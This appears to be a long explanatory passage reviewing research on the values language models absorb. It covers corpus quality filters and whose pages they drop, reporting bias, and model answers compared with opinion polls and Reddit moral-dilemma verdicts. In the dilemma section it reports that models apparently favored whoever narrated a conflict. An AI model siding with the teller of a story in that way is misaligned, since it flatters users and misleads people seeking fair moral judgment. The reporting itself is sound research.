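Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the filter that OpenAI had described for GPT-3. They took 240 million words as examples of good text, a third each from Wikipedia, Books3 and OpenWebText, and another 240 million words as examples of ordinary text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They then used logistic regression, a statistical method, to give a weight to each word or short sequence of words, with positive weights for those more typical of the good text. The filter scores a new page by adding up the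 weights of the words on it and converting the sum z into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), that the page belongs with the good examples. The filter was right 92% of the time on text outside its training set.

The developer also needs a rule for using the scores to choose pages. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) lists several such rules. The developers of RedPajama, an open corpus, applied a cutoff of 0.25 to the scores from a similar filter. GPT-3's developers selected pages at random, giving higher-scoring pages a better chance of being chosen.

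The score measures how closely a page resembles the reference text, and nobody in this procedure judges whether the page is good. Gururangan and colleagues showed that such scores can differ widely from other ideas of quality. Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets scored about the same. Scores for English-language exam essays correlated only weakly (0.12) with the examiners' marks. Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored lower than amateur fan fiction.

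The filter also gives higher scores to some subjects and styles than to others. Among opinion pieces in school newspapers, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food. Doubling an article's length added 9 points, and using "I", "we" or "you" subtracted 5. Exam essays on whether advertisements exaggerate scored far higher than essays on whether it is best to travel in a group, which people tended to answer from personal experience. Such a filter therefore favors text about public affairs over people's accounts of their own lives, which are a main source of evidence about how they actually behave.

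### Whose pages a filter removes

To connect the scores with places, Gururangan and colleagues collected 910,000 newspaper articles from 1,410 American high schools and matched the schools to census data. Newspapers scored higher if they came from larger schools or from richer, better-educated and more urban areas.

Each effect was modest after controlling for the others. Doubling local home values added one percentage point to a newspaper's average score, as did a 17-point rise in the share of adults with a degree. Newspapers in wholly rural counties scored about 7 points below those in wholly urban ones. Public schools scored slightly higher than private ones, so the filter did not favor every kind of privilege. Together, the factors explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

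A strict cutoff can turn a modest difference in average scores into a large difference in how much text is kept. Suppose rural articles average 30 points and urban ones 37, a gap that a reader comparing two articles might not notice. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 14, a cutoff of 58 keeps about 2% of the rural articles and 7% of the urban ones. An urban article is then about three times as likely as a rural one to end up in the training text.

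Lucy and colleagues examined websites run by adults. They found 10.3 million sites in Common Crawl with an "about" page, and extracted the owners' occupations, other roles and locations from these pages. They then ran ten filters on one other page from each site. Most of the filters only produce a score, so the researchers looked at whose pages were most often in the top or bottom tenth of scores.

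Wettig and colleagues later used the same websites to test a newer kind of filter. They had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI assistant model, compare 250,000 pairs of texts on each of four criteria, such as which text had more educational value. They then trained a small model to give each text a rating s, so that the probability of preferring text B to text A was 1/(1 + e^(−(s_B − s_A))). They kept a tenth of the pages, drawing each with probability proportional to e^(s/τ), where a lower τ makes the selection stricter.

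The table gives some of the roles that each filter treated best and worst.

| What the filter looks for | Roles it favored | Roles it disfavored | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resemblance to Wikipedia, books and popular links | Correspondent, game developer, historian | Home inspector, realtor, real estate agent | Lucy and colleagues |
| Resemblance to Wikipedia alone | Soprano, conductor, composer | Wedding planner, dental assistant, "momma" | Lucy and colleagues |
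| Rules on length, repetition, symbols and common words | Counsellor, executive coach, psychotherapist | Jewelry designer, retoucher, illustrator | Lucy and colleagues |
| Educational value | Pathologist, postdoctoral fellow, classroom teacher | Band, DJ, drummer | Wettig and colleagues |
| Expertise needed to understand the text | Postdoctoral fellow, research scientist, associate professor | "Mommy", crafter, quilter | Wettig and colleagues |

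Much of this follows from subject matter, since a filter modeled on news and encyclopedias keeps the pages of people who write about news and scholarship. But Lucy and colleagues also found a small tendency for quality classifiers to give lower scores to pages by people in less prestigious occupations. They had expected organizations to do better than individuals because organizations can afford editors, but individuals did better, partly because companies' pages are shorter and more repetitive.

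The expertise criterion kept 22% of pages by postdoctoral fellows and 6% of pages by women who called themselves "mommy", while an even-handed filter would have kept 10% of each. So a mother's views on what children owe their parents would have less than a third of the weight of a young researcher's. Always taking the highest-rated pages, instead of drawing at random, made the disparities much worse.

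Filters meant only to find English text also had side effects. One removed pages from Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages from Northern Europe, partly because it mistook product and place names for another language and partly because many of the pages really were in two languages. Another gave unusually high scores to religious writers. Keeping only its top tenth would have retained 32% of the pages by self-described Christians, compared with 10% of all pages. Developers use much looser cutoffs, so the actual effect is probably small, but it shows that a filter can favor people with particular values even when it was not designed to select for values.

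In Wettig and colleagues' method, the factor e^(s/τ) has the same form as the one by which a reward changes an assistant's answers during post-training, with τ in place of β. They show that, for large samples, training on the selected pages approximates training on a random selection and then rewarding the model for producing highly rated documents. An assistant's preferences can therefore influence the next model before its own post-training begins. GPT-3.5 also did not always apply the criteria as intended. Some pages got high ratings for educational value because they were about schools.

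These audits describe filters from before 2025, and current filters may treat the same people differently. Lucy and colleagues point out that developers of prominent commercial models often document too little for anyone to reproduce their filters, so outsiders cannot easily check this.

Both audits measure how many pages stay in the corpus, so they could also miss what is lost when a model rewrites a page. If a developer had a model rewrite web pages before training, a quilter's page might survive as a tidy article on quilting, without her opinions, and it would not add to the removal rate. This is a guess that neither audit tests. Wikipedia's editors decided in March 2026 to block content generated by language models from the English edition, Reeves and colleagues report.

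### What people write about and what they leave out

Even a corpus that gave every person equal weight would record what people publish rather than what they do. People rarely write about ordinary conduct because they see no reason to mention it, a pattern called reporting bias. Suppose a town's shoppers make a million honest purchases in a year and commit 100 thefts. If people write about one theft in ten but only one honest purchase in 100,000, they will write about ten of each. In general, the ratio of two kinds of event in text is their ratio in life multiplied by the ratio of their reporting rates, which is 10,000 in this example.

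Different kinds of writing should misrepresent people in different ways. News and fiction overrepresent unusual and dramatic events, so they probably make people's behavior look more lurid than it is. Advice describes what people ought to do. Someone answering a stranger's question about a dishonest colleague risks nothing by recommending courage, and may never mention having kept quiet in the same position. A model that learned from a lot of advice would then acquire idealized values, in the sense of moral beliefs, even if it copied the text's proportions perfectly.

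This argument is plausible, but it is conjecture, because none of the audits above compared the conduct that a corpus describes with the conduct of the people who wrote it. Their measurements support it only in part. The rules on length and repetition removed 16% of counsellors' pages and 17% of psychotherapists', compared with 26% of individuals' pages in general, so text by people who give advice for a living seems to be kept unusually often. The GPT-3 filter's lower scores for "I" and "we" should also remove some of the confessions and anecdotes that show how people behave. But the filter also penalizes "you", which is common in advice, and it isn't clear which effect is larger.

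Fiction makes up a considerable part of some corpora, and the evidence about it is more direct. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (Roland and So, 2026) cites an analysis which found that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books in the training text of Meta's LLaMA were fiction. To find out what novels contribute, Roland and So trained two versions of BERT, an older Google model that learns by filling in missing words. They trained one on 2 billion words of Wikipedia and the other on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia plus 500 million words of self-published novels.

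Training on novels made the second model slightly worse at filling in words in Wikipedia articles (63% correct instead of 65%) and much better at it in other novels (66% instead of 54%). Even in Wikipedia articles, it did better on certain words, including "you", "she", "want", "know" and "could". When generating sentences, the first model produced encyclopedic statements about elections and pop singles. About half of the second model's sentences contained dialogue, and another quarter described characters' thoughts or actions.

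Roland and So then looked at the passages that novels had most helped the model predict, one from each of 50 authors. Every passage had more than one character, and nearly all were turning points with high stakes, such as violence, sex or a reconciliation after a car accident. This fits the idea that fiction teaches models more about dramatic moments than ordinary ones. However, the researchers defined turning points broadly, counting first meetings between lovers and the discovery of clues. They would need the same count for randomly chosen passages to tell whether these were unusual or typical of popular novels.

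The experiment measured how well a model predicts scenes, and a model can learn that betrayal is common in novels without learning to approve of it. Most novelists make it fairly clear whom readers should sympathize with, and newspapers rarely endorse the crimes they report. The events on a page can therefore suggest that people often behave badly, while the narrator's judgment on the same page suggests how they should have behaved.

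## Model answers compared with opinion surveys

Audits of training text show who wrote it, but not what a model learned from it. Researchers can test that directly by asking the model questions from opinion polls and comparing its answers with the published breakdown of how thousands of people answered. If the model has average values, the two sets of answers should match.

Researchers usually collect the model's answers in one of two ways. They can ask it the same question many times and count the answers, or they can list the options as A, B, C and D and read off the probability the model gives each letter as the next word. The second method takes a single query, and researchers using it ignore all other words the model might have produced and rescale the letters' probabilities to add up to one.

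### Measuring the distance between two sets of answers

The total variation distance is half the sum of the differences between the two sets of shares. If H(i) is the share of people who choose option i and M(i) is the model's share, it equals

½ Σ |H(i) − M(i)|.

This is the fraction of the model's answers that would have to change for the two sets to match, and it runs from 0 to 1. The Wasserstein distance also counts how far each answer would have to move along the scale. With K options in order, it is

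Σ |(H(1) + … + H(k)) − (M(1) + … + M(k))|, summed over k from 1 to K − 1.

With four options it runs from 0 to 3. Suppose a poll asks how much people trust their neighbors:

| Who answers | A great deal | A fair amount | Not much | Not at all | Total variation | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | | |
| Model that is slightly less trusting | 20% | 50% | 20% | 10% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
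| Model that is often hostile | 20% | 30% | 20% | 30% | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Equal guessing | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Most common answer every time | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.60 | 1.00 |

Total variation gives the first two models the same error, although one moved a fifth of its answers by a single step and the other moved the same share across the whole scale. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) uses the Wasserstein distance for this reason.

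Equal guessing ties with the better model here on total variation, even though it requires no knowledge of anyone's opinions. A model's distance therefore means little unless it is compared with the distance for equal guessing. The Wasserstein distance also penalizes middling answers lightly. A model that always answered "a fair amount" would score 0.80, better than one that always gave the most common answer.

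### Whose opinions the first models resembled

Santurkar and colleagues gave nine OpenAI and AI21 Labs models 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center's American polls, on subjects from guns to personal relationships. They compared the probabilities the models assigned to the answer letters with the answers of the American public and of 60 groups within it. Their score is 1 − W/(N − 1), where W is the Wasserstein distance and N is the number of options, so a perfect match scores 1. In the example above, the slightly less trusting model scores 0.93 and the one that always gives the most common answer scores 0.67.

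Each of the 60 groups was closer in opinion to the public as a whole than any model was. Most models matched the public about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change. The base models came closest to people with moderate politics and low incomes, while OpenAI's post-trained models came closest to liberal, educated and wealthy people. AI21's post-trained model still resembled the base models, so post-training does not always cause this shift.

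The table shows some scores for OpenAI's base model, davinci, and its most heavily post-trained model, text-davinci-003.

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The post-trained model's answers were closer to those of liberals than to those of conservatives. They were further from every group in the table than the base model's answers were, though the difference was smallest for liberals and the rich.

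The reason seems to be that text-davinci-003's answers no longer reflected the disagreement within a group. It typically gave more than 99% of the probability to one option, and it approved of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time, which no large group of Democrats would do. Santurkar and colleagues tested whether it had adopted a group's most common views by shifting each group's answers toward the most popular ones, as lowering a model's temperature does, and comparing again. On contentious topics, the model matched the adjusted views of liberals and moderates, so its values were close to the modal values of part of the population.

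Researchers told models to answer 500 contentious questions as a member of each of 22 groups. Most models' answers moved only somewhat closer to those of the assigned group, and models that had represented some groups better than others continued to do so.

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the comparison to other countries. They asked one post-trained Anthropic model 2,556 questions from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey. Its answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. They didn't test a base model, so the study can't establish whether this similarity came from the training text or the post-training. They varied the amount of reward training and were surprised to find no strong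 effect on which countries the model resembled.

This model also put far too much probability on a single answer. Asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, it gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, though 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose it. Naming a country changed the model's answers, but it still put too much probability on one of them. About 31% of Russians consider sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable and 42% consider it acceptable. When the researchers asked how a Russian would answer, the model gave "unacceptable" a probability of 73.9% and "acceptable" 0.5%.

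### Option order and forced choices

The finding that base models resemble people with low incomes is puzzling, because educated people seem to write a disproportionate share of the training text. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) offer an explanation unrelated to who wrote the text. They gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a Census Bureau survey of facts such as sex, health insurance and income. Nearly all Americans say that they have not given birth in the past year, and they divide almost evenly between male and female. The base models' answers were about as spread out on one of these questions as on the other.

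The letter probabilities largely reflected a preference for certain letters, especially "A". When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged each base model's answers over the possible orders of the options, every option came out about equally likely. Such a model will seem to represent whichever group's answers are most evenly spread. They found that this explained the apparent resemblances both in the census survey and in opinion surveys used in earlier studies. Base models may therefore have looked like low-income Americans only because that group's answers were more evenly spread.

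This is a strong objection to ranking groups by small differences in score, but it is weaker as evidence about what base models have learned. The census questions ask for facts about a respondent the model has no information about, and the study suggests that small models may not have learned to handle lettered options. Averaging over answer orders can also hide strong opinions, since a model that puts all its probability on a different answer in each order will look evenly divided. Santurkar and colleagues reported that their results held up when they changed the order of the options.

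Studies of this kind still have to account for the order of the answer options. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reversed the answer scale for half of a small model's responses and found that its average answers moved by about 0.20 on a 0-to-1 scale. That model favored options near the end of the list, so researchers cannot simply correct for a bias toward "A". The study kept equal numbers of answers in each order so that the effects would roughly cancel.

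Lettered options also force a choice the model might not otherwise make. In its written reply to the question about unmarried adults, the Anthropic model picked "Depends on the situation" but added that, as an AI system, it had no personal beliefs on such issues. A researcher who reads only the letter will record an opinion and miss the disclaimer. Post-trained models in Santurkar and colleagues' study refused as little as 1–2% of the time, although developers encourage such models not to take sides on contentious issues.

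### Emulation and estimation on the same questions

Grief-Albert and colleagues avoided both problems by leaving out the answer options. In the emulation part of *Emulate or Estimate?*, base models continued an interview transcript from the point where the participant was about to speak. Post-trained models were told to answer as a survey participant. Each model answered each question 100 times in its own words, and another model sorted the replies.

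Grief-Albert and colleagues took 59 questions, each with four possible answers, from a 2019 Pew poll on economic inequality. They asked each question once with no description of the respondent and once for each of six groups: Democrats, Republicans, the very liberal, the very conservative, Protestants and people with high incomes. They used three pairs of open models, each a base model and its post-trained version. They used Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic assistant with no public base model, only for estimation. The table gives the average errors.

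| Model | Emulation, total variation | Emulation, Wasserstein | Estimation, total variation | Estimation, Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 0.263 | 0.457 | 0.236 | 0.492 |
| Qwen3-14B, post-trained | 0.458 | 0.703 | 0.213 | 0.422 |
| Olmo-3-7B, base | 0.248 | 0.415 | 0.278 | 0.605 |
| Olmo-3-7B, post-trained | 0.372 | 0.573 | 0.285 | 0.603 |
| Olmo-3-32B, base | 0.274 | 0.443 | 0.223 | 0.460 |
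| Olmo-3-32B, post-trained | 0.427 | 0.643 | 0.185 | 0.347 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | | | 0.142 | 0.267 |
| Equal guessing | 0.271 | 0.582 | 0.271 | 0.582 |

In emulation, the base model did better than its post-trained counterpart in every group and on both measures. On total variation, all three post-trained models did worse than assigning equal probability to every answer. The researchers set the post-trained models' temperature to 1.5 to encourage variety, but two of these models' replies to the same question still shared 8 to 14 times as many word pairs as two replies from the base model.

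The base models did less well than their lead suggests. They beat a guess that gave every answer equal probability in 20 of 21 comparisons by Wasserstein distance, but in only 11 by total variation. Wasserstein distance penalizes middling answers lightly, so part of their success may come from avoiding the ends of the scale. The largest base model was no better at emulation than the smallest.

The differences between groups are better evidence that the base models had learned something about people. Grief-Albert and colleagues measured how far apart each pair of groups was in the human answers and in the model's. The two sets of 15 distances had rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.75 for base models and 0.35 to 0.59 for post-trained ones. Base models shrank the distances to about 70% of their size in the human answers, and post-trained models roughly doubled them. If Democrats' and Republicans'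 answers differed by 20 percentage points, a base model's answers for the two parties would differ by about 14 points and a post-trained model's by about 40.

The shrinkage in base models may be greater than these figures suggest. With about 80 usable replies per question, two groups with identical views would appear to differ somewhat by chance, which inflates the measured distances.

The study notes that the doubling is consistent with stereotyped personas, but a general loss of variety could also produce it. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another agree with a statement. A temperature of 0.5 would change these shares to 69% and 31%, nearly doubling the difference from 20 points to 38. Post-training might therefore exaggerate group differences by making every answer more certain, without adding any false belief about Democrats or Protestants. Grief-Albert and colleagues also consider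 it an open question whether the Assistant's persona or a simpler loss of variety is responsible.

The order was reversed in estimation, except in the smallest pair, whose two models were about equal. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with a total variation distance of 0.142, which means that about one answer in seven was in the wrong category. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) describes the same contrast in other work on opinion surveys. The percentages a model states are closer to human answers than its letter probabilities are, because the letter probabilities tend to concentrate on one or two options.

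The study is limited to questions from one survey on one subject. Americans answered them in 2019, but the models' training text runs to 2024 or 2025. Developers do not release the base models behind their strongest assistants, so outside researchers cannot check whether the pattern holds for those models. The model that sorted the replies agreed with a human annotator from the research team 74% of the time. The two kinds of model also received different prompts, although a separate test with letter probabilities again favored the base models.

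Estimation seems to work less reliably for moral norms. Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, asked 11 post-trained models how many people would agree with each of 400 rules of thumb, many taken from advice columns and online confessions. American annotators had already answered the same question. All the models came closest to the most common answers of people under 40, and eight of the 11 were closest to those earning $75,000–100,000. But with only 100 annotators, some of these groups were tiny. The results also depended heavily on wording, as adding descriptions of the five options raised Llama-3.1-8B's average error from about 0.8 steps to about 2.5.

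### Where the variety disappears

Comparing a base model with a finished assistant doesn't show which part of post-training narrowed the answers. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, examined the stages separately using Tulu 3, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B whose developers released a copy after each stage. The test used 10,000 World Values Survey answers from people in 12 countries. For each answer, the model read about 60 words on the respondent's age, country, religion and general outlook, then predicted the answer.

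Ziaei divided the standard deviation of the model's answers by that of the human answers, so a ratio of 1 means that the model's answers vary as much as the human ones. The base model's ratio was 1.22, so its answers varied too much. The ratio fell to 0.59 after the first stage of further training, which used example answers. It was 0.64 and 0.60 after the two later stages, which used preferences and rewards. The share of individual answers that the model predicted correctly rose only from 50.3% to 51.2% in the first stage.

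Here, the answers lost variety during training on example replies, although in theory reward training should reduce variety most. This doesn't contradict the theory, since examples of good assistant replies presumably contain much less disagreement than exists among the public. But it suggests that developers could narrow a model's values before any rater has expressed a preference.

The base model also had the lowest Wasserstein distance from the population's answers of the 16 models in the study, at 0.52, compared with 0.59 for GPT-4o and 0.68 for Claude Opus 4. The margins of error overlap, and the base model made larger errors about individuals than most of the other models did.

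Predicting individuals' answers accurately can conflict with reproducing a group's spread of opinion. Suppose 60 people in a group say yes and 40 say no, and nothing in their descriptions distinguishes them. A model that predicts yes for everyone is right 60% of the time but makes the group look unanimous. One that says yes 60% of the time at random reproduces the split but is right only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Training a model to predict individuals as accurately as possible therefore trains it to give modal answers.

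When Ziaei trained a Tulu 3 model on 100,000 survey answers to improve its predictions, accuracy rose from 49.7% to 57.9%, but the variety of its answers fell from 0.64 to 0.50. The model kept only 11% of the human spread for Nigeria, compared with 70–87% for the Western countries. Variety fell because the model assigned nearly all the probability to one answer for each described person. A low sampling temperature was not the cause, since raising it from 0 to 1 changed fewer than 4% of the answers.

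Changing the prompt can also make a model agree more with individuals but match the overall distribution of answers less closely, though this seems to be uncommon. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, had three models predict how 340 Americans had answered two questions about vaccines. Rewriting the prompt as a formal survey record raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's agreement with individuals on the question about federal oversight of vaccine safety, but it moved the overall distribution further from the real one. Agreement rose because the model's predictions were more varied, not because its errors were smaller. This happened with one model on one question, and 15 of the 17 clear changes in the distribution across the experiment were improvements.

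### Models and people around the world

Later work has mostly confirmed that assistants are closest to the opinions of a few countries. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) compares the percentages that post-trained models stated for 144 World Values Survey questions with answers from 66 countries and regions. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, was not especially close to China. It scored 0.90 for the United States and 0.89 for Chile, but 0.79 for Egypt and Myanmar.

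Some of these resemblances arise because a country whose opinions are near the world average will be fairly close to any model with middling answers. Liu and colleagues therefore measured how close each country was to the average of all the human answers. Given that closeness, the model matched the United States about as well as expected, some other rich countries better than expected, and Chile worse.

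It is less clear whether asking questions in a country's own language brings a model's answers closer to those of its people. Durmus and colleagues found that asking in Russian left the model closer to Americans than to Russians. Liu and colleagues found that using a country's own language improved the match in more than 82% of their comparisons, though the gains were modest. Asking in Chinese, for example, raised the average score for China from 0.81 to 0.84. Liu and colleagues used the survey's official translations, while Durmus and colleagues used the model's own translations, which native speakers checked.

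Country averages also hide disagreement within countries. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) studied this disagreement among 15,000 people chosen to represent the populations of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. It used two scales that summarize much of the variation in the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular and rational values. The other runs from survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasize autonomy and tolerance.

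Participants saw everyday requests to a chatbot, rather than survey questions, and chose the reply they liked best. For example, someone who writes about a bereavement might receive a reply that draws on faith or one that says healing takes time. The researchers had selected three model-generated replies to each request, one for each end of a scale and a balanced one. They then had 21 models answer the same requests freely and used GPT-4o to judge where each reply fell on the scale.

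People's preferences centered on the balanced replies and varied widely in every country. In English, all 21 models gave almost exclusively secular and self-expressive replies, a position that matched only 41% of people's scores. A model's four replies to the same request often included no traditional or survival-oriented answer, though how often depended on the model and the scale. In Hindi, some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

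The comparison probably exaggerates how much more people vary than models do. The models answered all 60 requests, but each participant saw only 20, of which perhaps seven concerned each scale. An average of seven choices is noisy, so even if everyone chose at random among the three selected replies, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. But this noise doesn't explain why the models are all on the same side of the center.

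American opinion does not easily explain how secular these assistants are, either. *Measuring the Machine* describes the United States as strongly self-expressive but more religious and nationalist than other industrial democracies, so a model that copied the average American should be less secular than these assistants.

The models could write the missing replies. When the researchers asked a model for four replies at once that represented diverse values, the share of sets with a traditional reply rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented one rose from 30% to 53%. The default replies thus reflect the values the assistant tends to express, not all the values it can express. Zhang and colleagues point out that this tendency can perpetuate itself, because developers often collect preferences by asking people to choose among a model's replies, and people can't choose a view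 that none of the replies expresses.

### Matching the answers without matching the people

A model could match the public on every question and still not resemble any real person, because certain opinions tend to go together. For instance, people who want religion to have a larger role in society may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, tested for this with four small post-trained models. Each model answered 143 questions from the World Values Survey in one long conversation, then repeated the survey in many more. Each conversation counted as one respondent. Libovický then compared the correlation between answers to each pair of questions with the correlation among real respondents.

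A version of Mistral had the best match on individual questions but did poorly on this test. Its pattern of correlations was 1.62 away from the American one, whereas the distances between the human populations in the study ranged from 0.64 to 0.95. Its answers were also too strongly correlated overall, which made its simulated respondents more ideologically consistent than real ones.

The same study shows that the sampling method can greatly change the result. When Mistral explained its reasoning first and sampled its answers at a temperature of 0.7, the mean squared difference between its average answers and those of Americans was 0.022, about the same as between some Western countries. When it reasoned first but always chose the most probable next word, the difference was 0.188, compared with 0.069 between Germany and Iran. Depending on the method, a researcher could have concluded that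 the model's answers were close to those of Americans or more unusual than those of any country in the study. Previous studies have used both kinds of sampling, and some did not report which they used.

### How far "average" fits

Base models can fairly be described as having average human values, but they don't reproduce the public's views accurately in detail. They express a wide range of views and roughly capture how groups compare with one another. On the details, they are often little more accurate than assigning every answer equal probability, and their answers can be either more or less varied than the public's.

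Some of this inaccuracy may come from the training text rather than from poor prediction. People who write more contribute more of that text, so even a base model that reproduced its opinions perfectly would differ from the poll wherever prolific writers disagree with everyone else. None of these studies measured the opinions in the training text, so their results cannot separate the two sources of error.

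Most assistants give much less varied answers than people do, even when researchers tell them to play many different respondents, so they do not have average values in this sense. "Modal" describes some of them better, but the answer they settle on need not be the public's most common one. In Huang and Lee's study, 70% of respondents agreed that vaccines are safe and 4% disagreed. GPT-5.4-mini predicted that everyone would agree. Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted that 34% would disagree, and its answers varied more than the real ones. The three models predicted hardly any neutral answers, although 26% of respondents gave one.

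Surveys are also poorly suited to showing whether the remaining differences are idealized, because they record only what people profess. Santurkar and colleagues note that Pew's panel has had problems with socially desirable responding. The surveys do establish that an assistant's own answers can be far from the public's even when it can report the public's opinions fairly accurately. The strongest assistant tested came closest to average values when researchers asked it to report other people's values.

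## Model verdicts compared with human verdicts on moral dilemmas

Opinion surveys mostly cover policies and ways of life. In a dilemma, the respondent judges whether somebody acted wrongly in one situation, which is closer to what people ask an assistant when they want moral advice. Researchers often report how frequently a model agrees with most human judges. Good models have high agreement rates, but these are weak evidence about whether the models' values are average or modal.

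### Why agreement with the majority is not enough

Suppose 60% of judges think a woman was right to refuse her brother a loan, and 40% think she was wrong. The consensus level is the share of judges on the majority side, here 0.6. Now suppose researchers put the case many times to four hypothetical models.

| Kind of model | Answers "right" | Agreement with the majority | Gap from the human share |
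|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Modal | 100% | 100% | 0.4 |
| Evenly split | 50% | 50% | 0.1 |
| Always on the minority side | 0% | 0% | 0.6 |

Suppose 60% of human judges give one verdict on a dilemma and 40% give the other. A modal model, which always gives the majority verdict, agrees with the majority perfectly, but the share of its answers giving each verdict differs from the judges' by 0.4. An average model, which gives each verdict as often as the judges do, matches their split exactly but agrees with the majority only 60% of the time. Some researchers instead compare the model's most common answer with the majority verdict, which gives both models a perfect score. Agreement with the majority therefore either favors the modal model or does not distinguish between the two.

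With only two verdicts, the gap in the last column equals the total variation distance. At a consensus level of c, a modal model has a gap of 1 − c and an evenly split one has a gap of c − 0.5. If a collection of dilemmas is spread evenly from tied to unanimous votes, both gaps average 0.25. On such a collection, a model's average gap must be clearly below 0.25 to show that it follows people's divisions better than these two policies do.

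### Dilemmas from an online forum

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) compares model and human verdicts using r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers collected 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024. Models tend to side with a narrator and may have memorized discussions from the forum, so the researchers had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each post as a neutral account. They kept only the 7% of posts that GPT-4o-mini never identified as coming from the forum. Their Moral Dilemma Dataset has 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 human verdicts, or about 32 per dilemma. In one dilemma, a supervisor writes up her 16-year-old sister, a new cashier, for breaking a rule the girl didn't know about.

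Ten post-trained models judged the conduct in each dilemma "acceptable" or "unacceptable" as many times as people did. The dataset has almost the same number of dilemmas in each of five bands of consensus, so the 0.25 benchmark applies. The table gives the average gaps.

| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| o3-mini | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.34 | 0.25 |
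| Claude 3 Opus | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Mistral Large | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| DBRX Instruct | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Answers pooled from all ten | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Always the majority side (calculated) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always an even split (calculated) | 0.25 | 0.25 |

At a temperature of 1, only o1 and o3-mini beat the benchmark, and only slightly. Russo and colleagues summarize the gap as 0.25 for OpenAI's models and 0.28 for Anthropic's, although their own figures for the three Claude models range from 0.29 to 0.33. Pooling the models' answers reduced the gap to 0.22. Telling the models to answer as Reddit users, with ages and genders like those of the real commenters, gave a gap of 0.29, and using profiles inferred from the commenters' posting histories gave 0.27.

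The most contested dilemmas can show whether a model behaves more like the modal policy or the even split, which the overall average can't. Where consensus is between 0.5 and 0.6, an even split would have a gap of about 0.05 and a modal model about 0.45. The observed gap where consensus was near 0.5 was about 0.34 for OpenAI's models and 0.3 for the pooled answers, so the models are much closer to the modal policy. If 55% of people take one side, a gap of 0.34 could mean that a model takes it 89% of the time.

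The results at a temperature of zero suggest the models often give the minority verdict. A model that always repeats one verdict has a gap of 1 − c if that verdict is the majority's and c if it is the minority's. The second gap is larger by 2c − 1, which averages 0.5 across the dataset. GPT-4o-mini's gap of 0.34 is 0.09 above the modal benchmark, so it would have given the minority verdict in about 18% of dilemmas (0.09/0.5). The same calculation gives 8% for o1 and 32% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These estimates assume that minority verdicts were equally common at every level of consensus, and they would be higher if most occurred in contested dilemmas.

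### Lenient and severe models

In an earlier version of the paper, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) wrote that the dominant verdict in contested cases was usually "acceptable", but the published version omits this remark. If it is right, the models were lenient in these cases rather than modal, since a modal model would condemn conduct that 55% of people condemned.

A lenient model can appear to agree with the majority because commenters acquit most narrators. The earlier version of the paper reports that 63% of comments acquitted the narrator and 27% condemned them, but the published version reverses these figures. The earlier version's figures seem more likely to be correct, because *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) found that the forum's top-rated comment acquitted the narrator in 76% of 10,826 earlier posts.

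Some of the leniency came from the way people wrote the posts. Russo and colleagues found that, on the original text, models matched the commenters well when more than 90% supported the narrator (KL divergence of 0.12) but less well when more than 90% condemned the narrator (above 0.35). After the neutral rewriting, the figures were 0.12 and 0.14. The models had apparently favored whoever told the story, so a test based on the original posts would have made their moral standards look laxer than they were.

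Leniency isn't universal. Sachdeva and van Nuenen gave seven older models the original posts and let them blame the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or ask for more information.

| Judge | Only the other party at fault | Only the narrator at fault | Any other verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated Reddit comment | 76% | 17% | 7% |
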